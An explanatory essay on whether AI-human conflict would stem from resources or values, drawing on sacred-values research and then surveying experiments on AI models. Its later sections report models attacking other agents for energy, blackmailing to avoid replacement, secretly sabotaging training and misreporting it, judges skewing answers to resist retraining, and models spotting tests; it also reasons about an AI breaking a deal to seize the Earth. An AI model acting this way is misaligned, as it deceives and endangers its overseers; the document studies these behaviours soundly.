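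Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the first version of one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no Palestinian refugees. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which they held sacred. This concession changed little in practice, since no refugees would return under any version.

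The money made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal, while other participants became less opposed to it. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among refugees, it roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut intense support for a violent response to about a quarter. The deals were imaginary, and people might behave differently if the money were real.

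In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) concludes that bargaining models leave out what keeps many wars going. He accepts that holy land can be physically divided but argues that it is "effectively indivisible" because of what it means to the people who fight for it.

However, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, found more room for compromise in the same conflict. In 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank peace deals. Each deal either changed or kept the present arrangement on each of eight issues, including settlements, water and the status of Jerusalem, which made 256 combinations. On average, both peoples preferred 55 of them to the status quo.

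The two findings are compatible. Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people were willing to make trade-offs, and they estimated average preferences, which can hide a large minority of absolutists. Such a minority might still wreck a deal that most people would accept. The survey also predates the October 7, 2023 attack and the war in Gaza, and Israelis who had experienced violence were already less willing to compromise.

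### Wars and mass killings

Civil wars offer some evidence about what makes a conflict hard to settle. Svensson's *Fighting with Faith* (2007) examined every pairing of a government and a rebel group in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program from 1989 to 2003. Pairs were significantly less likely to end their war by negotiation if either side made explicit religious demands, but belonging to different religions made no difference. This fits the distinction between value divergence and value conflict, because two sides can hold different beliefs without either demanding that the other live by its beliefs.

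The evidence is mixed. According to E-IR, an international relations website, Russell Leng and Patrick Regan compared more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995 and found that differences in religious identity made mediation harder. But groups that make religious demands may differ from other groups in many ways, so neither study proves that values alone kept the wars going.

Mass killings can have both resource and ideological motives. In 1941 German planners expected tens of millions of Soviet people to starve because Germany would take their food. Contempt for Slavs made the plan easier to accept, but its purpose was to get the food. The murder of the Jews went on even when it deprived Germany of resources. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers around Lublin in two days, although many of them were doing war work. The Lublin shootings show that needing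 people's labour protects them only weakly in a value conflict, though these two cases cannot show which motive kills more people.

### What carries over to AI

An AI might have no sacred values. Atran traces them to people's sense of belonging to a group and to rituals and shared suffering, and an AI need not have any of these. It might be willing to trade anything it values for enough of something else, which would make it easier to bargain with. But an AI that learned from human writing might learn to treat some things as non-negotiable, and developers might deliberately train it to have absolute rules.

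Humans bargaining with an AI would certainly have sacred values. If the AI offered everyone a comfortable life in return for control of the world, many people might react as the absolutists did to the offer of money. A larger offer could make them angrier. The AI might do better to give up something it cared about, or to acknowledge the humans' right to govern themselves.

AIs could also make promises that states cannot. Clifton suggests that they might inspect each other's inner workings or build successors designed to keep an agreement. People cannot currently read an AI's intentions reliably enough for this. Better ways of making promises could also be dangerous, because they would make threats more credible too. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, each has a reason to throw away the steering wheel first, and if both do it at once, they crash.

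### When two value systems can trade

Different values can make a deal easier. Suppose humans value the Earth at 9 and distant space at 1, while an AI values the Earth at 1 and distant space at 9. The table compares three outcomes, assuming that each side has an even chance of winning a war and that the war would destroy a fifth of everything.

| Outcome | Worth to humans | Worth to the AI |
|---|---|---|
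| War | 4 | 4 |
| Each side gets half of the Earth and half of space | 5 | 5 |
| Humans get the Earth and the AI gets space | 9 | 9 |

The two sides can get 18 points in total because they want different things. If both had valued the Earth at 9, no division could have given them more than 10.

But the trade might not last. With all the resources of space, the AI could become strong enough to take the Earth as well. If the Earth was worth one point to it and it lost half a point in the attack, it would gain half a point by breaking the agreement. It would have a reason to keep its word only if it would lose more by attacking than the Earth was worth to it, or if it cared enough about the people there. Handing over space in stages might help. Baliga and Sjöström note that a series of short-term deals can sometimes keep the peace if each concession strengthens the other side only slightly.

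Two sides that object to each other's behaviour can also trade concessions. Suppose humans gain 1 point from factory farming and the AI loses 3, while the AI gains 1 point from running simulations of dead people and humans lose 3. Each side is at −2. If both stop, each is at 0. This trade would work even if everyone had all the resources they could use, because each side is offering to change its behaviour rather than give up resources.

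Such a trade is impossible if one side has nothing the other would accept in return. Living far from humans would not satisfy an AI that thought every human birth was wrong. It might tolerate some births in exchange for help with another of its goals. But if it cared only about preventing births, people could offer it only fewer children, and many would refuse to bargain over that.

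## What experiments on AI models show about the two motives

Today's AI models cannot seize farmland or stop people from having children, but researchers can observe how they act in much smaller conflicts. Researchers make energy scarce in some experiments, and in others they threaten to replace a model or ask it to help with work it might object to. Nearly all of these experiments take place in simulations, and few were designed to separate conflicts over resources from conflicts over values.

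### Killing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid, by putting language models in control of the creatures. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could give each other energy, or kill each other and take it. Masumori and Ikegami listed these options in the instructions but never told the models to stay alive.

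When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of trials.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the plenty test, but the two situations differed in the number of agents as well as the supply of energy. GPT-4o also sometimes killed other agents in a larger simulation that did contain food. The victims were other AI agents, and a model might treat humans differently.

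The results are sensitive to wording. When the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so attacks probably fell from five to one. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

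Masumori and Ikegami describe the behaviour as a survival instinct, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a lethal poisoned area. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed to get energy in half the earlier trials, walked into the poison every time. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials. A strong drive to survive would explain GPT-4o's behaviour in both experiments, but not Gemini's. Gemini may have done what each set of instructions seemed to require.

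### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

The best-known experiments of this kind come from a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which placed models from several developers in fictional companies. It varied two pressures separately: a clash between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, and a threat to replace the model. Either pressure could lead models to do harm. The harmful actions came in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, according to a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

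The clash of goals is fairly easy to classify as a conflict over values. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026), one of the assigned goals was "serving American interests". If a company decided to serve other interests instead, giving the model more computers would not resolve the conflict. However, the researchers supplied the value in the model's instructions and could have supplied a different one.

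What a model stands to lose from being replaced depends on what it cares about, as in the earlier example of an AI that resists being switched off. Replacement looks more like a resource threat, because the company wants to run something else in the model's place, but a model whose only goal is to prevent fraud loses nothing if its successor will prevent fraud just as well. It does have a reason to resist a successor that will approve payments as fast as possible. A model that cares about its own continued operation has a reason to resist either successor unless it can keep running elsewhere. The blackmail alone therefore does not show whether the model is defending its goal, its existence or its place on the machine.

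Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reran the blackmail scenario on a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The model used blackmail in 11 of 60 runs with no assigned goal, and in 23 of 60 with a goal that put results above ethics. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the goal probably mattered, but the model didn't need an assigned goal to use blackmail.

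### Threats to self, goals and resources

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 fictional workplaces, with 25 runs in each. The threats to the AI are based on the instrumental convergence thesis. In some scenarios, the company plans to switch the AI off or change its goal. In others, the company will deny the AI better reasoning, take away its tools, or cut its resources, such as data or computing power. Each scenario also gives the AI an opportunity to misbehave.

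For example, an AI that checks insurance claims may lose access to an archive of past claims. The company will decide whether to end that access after a trial that counts the frauds the AI catches but not its false alarms, so the AI could protect its access by accusing honest customers. In another scenario, an employee wants the company to shut the AI down, and the AI is reviewing that employee's expenses.

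Threats to the AI's existence or goals tended to produce more misbehaviour than other threats, including threats to resources. This is weak evidence about motives, because the scenarios differed in the kind of misbehaviour they invited as well as in the threat. Keeping the archive requires false accusations against customers, while retaliating against the employee only requires holding up some expenses. A model might do one of these more readily than the other, whatever it stood to lose.

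The researchers also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
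| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Averaged over the ten models, the misbehaviour rate was 24% with both a threat and an opportunity, 17% with the opportunity alone, 8% with the threat alone and 0.5% with neither. Most of the misbehaviour therefore remained without the threat. Grok 4.20's rate fell only from 36% to 31%, and the two smallest GPT models misbehaved slightly more. An AI that inflates its results when nothing threatens it may just be taking an easy route to a better score.

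Some models may not have understood the situation. A second AI judged from each model's written reasoning whether the model was aware of the threat and the opportunity, recognised that exploiting the opportunity would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Gemini 3 Flash met all these conditions in 30% of its responses but misbehaved in 55%, so in at least a quarter of its responses it misbehaved without meeting them all. Its written reasoning in those cases shows no sign of a considered plan, though written reasoning can leave out what produced a decision.

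### Acting on an objection

Lynch and colleagues also tested what models do when they object to their work. In one scenario, an AI research agent helps a fictional team train another model. The team decides to remove the internal features that let that model report on itself. The agent objects that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent, but the project leader overrules the agent and restricts its right to post messages.

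In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the training so that it would remove nothing, and reported that the work had gone normally. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid any interference, and it did so once. All 11 interfered openly, in between 2 and 13 of their 20 runs.

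The agent objected to what the researchers were doing, so more computing power would not have settled the dispute. But much of the objection came from the scenario. The agent's instructions and old messages showed that it had already protested, so a model playing the part consistently would disapprove of the experiment even if it would not have otherwise. The scenario was also refined by trying it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, until it produced striking failures. The rates show that the behaviour recurs, but this tuning makes them a poor basis for ranking models.

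A more controlled experiment used models as judges. Each judge read conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an order, such as one to help with mass surveillance or to cause distress to other AIs. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

The researchers changed only what the judge read about how they would use its answer. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of 90 attempts when it read that a "no" would help to train future models not to refuse in this way, in 17% when it read that a "yes" would discourage the behaviour, and in 28% when it read of no consequence. Reversing the consequence cut Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74% to 3%.

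This is strong evidence that the consequence influenced the answers, because the conversations and the correct answer stayed the same. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Under the original definition, Claude judges given an explicit option to decline usually took it, but some still gave the wrong answer. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of attempts.

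No energy or computing power was at stake, so this looks like a value conflict. It also resembles an instrumental motive that Bostrom described, preserving one's present goals, because some of Opus 4.8's reasoning treated the training as a change to its own future versions. Other reasoning was about whether future AIs would help oppress people. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, between 1% and 14% for the four whose rates the researchers highlight. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models often think are right, and other models might distort their answers to protect different values.

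Sonnet 4.6 appears in several experiments, so its results help to distinguish the two motives. It misbehaved in only 0.2% of the *AM-Bench* runs, which threatened its existence, goals or resources. In the research scenario, it interfered openly in 11 of 20 runs, and as a judge it gave the wrong answer in 82% of attempts when the correct answer would help to train away the refusals. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and refusing to lie for an advantage is different from interfering with work one thinks is wrong. Still, a model can barely react to threats against itself and yet act readily on a moral objection.

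The values behind these actions were not hostile to humanity. An AI judge that lies to keep future models from helping with mass surveillance opposes its operator partly for the sake of other people. That can still be dangerous, because an AI certain of its moral judgement might override people who are right. The experiments show that current models can act against those in charge of them because of their values, but they do not show that these models object to human beings.

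Models can also do harm without either motive, by following a request. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an AI to alter company records to help conceal a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 19.

### Weighing a goal against a harm

Researchers can also ask models to choose between outcomes and infer what they value from their choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this across many situations and found that more capable models chose more consistently, as if each outcome had a score. It also reported cases in which models valued themselves over humans. These choices come closer to measuring *k*, the weight an AI gives to humans, than anything in the survival simulation, but a model might not act on the preferences it states.

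Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether a model's separate judgements about goals and harms predict what it does when pursuing a goal conflicts with avoiding a harm. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more serious. The harms ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. A single scale of importance correctly predicted 99% of the model's comparisons between goals, and a single scale of severity predicted 98% of its comparisons between harms.

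They then asked whether it would do a particular harm to save a particular goal. Its choices roughly followed a formula:

log-odds of choosing harm = constant + *a* × importance of the goal − *b* × severity of the harm

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a 20% chance. Because the formula adds log-odds, a more important goal multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the harm. Suppose the odds are 1 to 4 for a minor harm and 1 to 99 for a grave one, and a more important goal triples them. The chance of the minor harm rises from 20% to 43%, and the chance of the grave one rises from 1% to 3%.

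The formula explained over half the variation in choices that were not used to fit it. It implies that the model gives some weight to avoiding harm, but that an important enough goal can outweigh it. Earlier tests of blackmail and similar behaviour used goals near the middle of the scale, so they would probably have found more harm with a more important goal and less with a trivial one.

The format mattered as well. Adding a fictional setting moved the model towards refusal. Asking it to act through a software tool instead of answering in words increased the rate of harmful actions, and making it discover the facts for itself reduced the rate. Jaipersaud and Creager explain part of this by splitting the rate in two:

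rate of harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A model that reaches a decision in only 4 of 100 runs and chooses harm in 2 of them has a harm rate of 2%. A model that reaches a decision every time and refuses in 98 runs has the same rate, but it is much less willing to do harm. In the simulations where Qwen had to search a mailbox, its rate was low mostly because it failed to reach a decision. More capable models might reach one more often, so a low rate in a weak model is not always reassuring.

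### Hostile talk after narrow training

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can express hostility to humans without any conflict with them. After they trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, its answers to unrelated questions included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly much more widely.

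Scarcity cannot explain the model's answers, because nobody had threatened it or offered it anything. The answers also do not prove that the model had acquired a lasting wish to dominate people. Training it to deceive programmers may have made it act like a villain in the fiction it had learned from, and saying something cruel in conversation is different from trying to do it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad, but that some questions draw much worse answers than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which suggests that the hostile answers depend partly on what the model had already learned. The result also supports the earlier argument that an AI trained on human writing is more likely to have attitudes towards humans than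 one with random goals, although here the attitude may be only a role the model is playing.

### Why newer Claude models stopped blackmailing people

Anthropic's models have changed since the 2025 experiments. The company's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation.

The longer research report *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the old behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Almost all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so the models had little practice in acting well when using tools on their own. They seem to have treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI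 a name other than Claude.

Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, a larger collection of such stories and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This supports the idea that the models were playing a role, which makes the 2025 results weaker evidence that models want to survive. But an AI that blackmails an employee does the company the same damage even if it is imitating a character.

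Some improvements may also be limited to situations similar to the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the test, and its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well, and seemed to improve behaviour in more situations.

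Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it had trained on similar situations. In unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved more often than later Claude models. *AM-Bench* found the same pattern, with misbehavior rates of 7.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's models also fell, from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 62%. These experiments predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rates may not hold for the newest models.

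### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes it is dealing with real people. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

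A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, and the test would then understate the danger. It could also blackmail a fictional executive because it thinks nobody will get hurt, and the test would then overstate the danger. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The two rates are similar, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a large difference, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

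Sutradhar and Roger found that telling their version of Qwen3.6-27B that the situation was real made no clear difference to whether it committed blackmail. They also trained models on invented documents to make them treat any statement in a special part of their instructions as true. In answers to simple questions, a small model's rate of acting on new false statements rose from 9% to 86%.

This could eventually let researchers test a model that believes the situation is real. In early trials, researchers learned little from it because small models often already acted as if their ordinary instructions were true. It might be more useful for larger models that are better at spotting a test. But a model that had only learned to act as if it believed the statements would look much like one that did believe them, especially if the researchers trained it to score high on their measure of belief.

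### A cleaner experiment

An experiment could separate the two motives by varying only the supply of a resource and the model's reason to object to a colleague's work. Suppose an AI agent that forecasts floods needs 100 computers. A colleague also needs 100, and the agent could secretly cancel the colleague's work. The experiment would vary whether the company has 100 computers or 200, and whether the colleague is predicting snowfall for a ski resort or tracking political dissidents.

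| Colleague's project | 100 computers | 200 computers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting snowfall | Reason to cancel: resources | No reason to cancel |
| Tracking dissidents | Reason to cancel: resources and values | Reason to cancel: values |

If the agent cancelled the snowfall project only when computers were short, its motive would be resources. If it cancelled the surveillance whether or not computers were short, it would be acting on a value. If it cancelled the snowfall project even with 200 computers, the cause would be something else, such as a mistake or a habit of taking any opportunity the scenario offers.

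The researchers should first find out what the model objects to by asking it in neutral settings, instead of writing the objection into its instructions. They should also let the agent protest openly or ask for more computers, because a choice between sabotage and failure shows little about what it would do if it had a reasonable alternative. They would need about 80 runs for each of the four combinations to tell a 20% cancellation rate from a 40% rate with reasonable confidence, and more for smaller differences. They should separately count the runs in which the agent never notices it could interfere.

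Further runs could test how the model responds to being replaced. The company would either keep the old model running elsewhere or switch it off, and its successor would pursue either the same goal or a different one. A model that cared only about preventing floods would accept being switched off if its successor did the job equally well. A model that cared about its own operation would resist being switched off even then, but would accept a move to another computer. Repeating all of these runs with different wording, different names for the AI, and both human and AI victims would show whether the same motive appeared each time or the model was following cues in the story.
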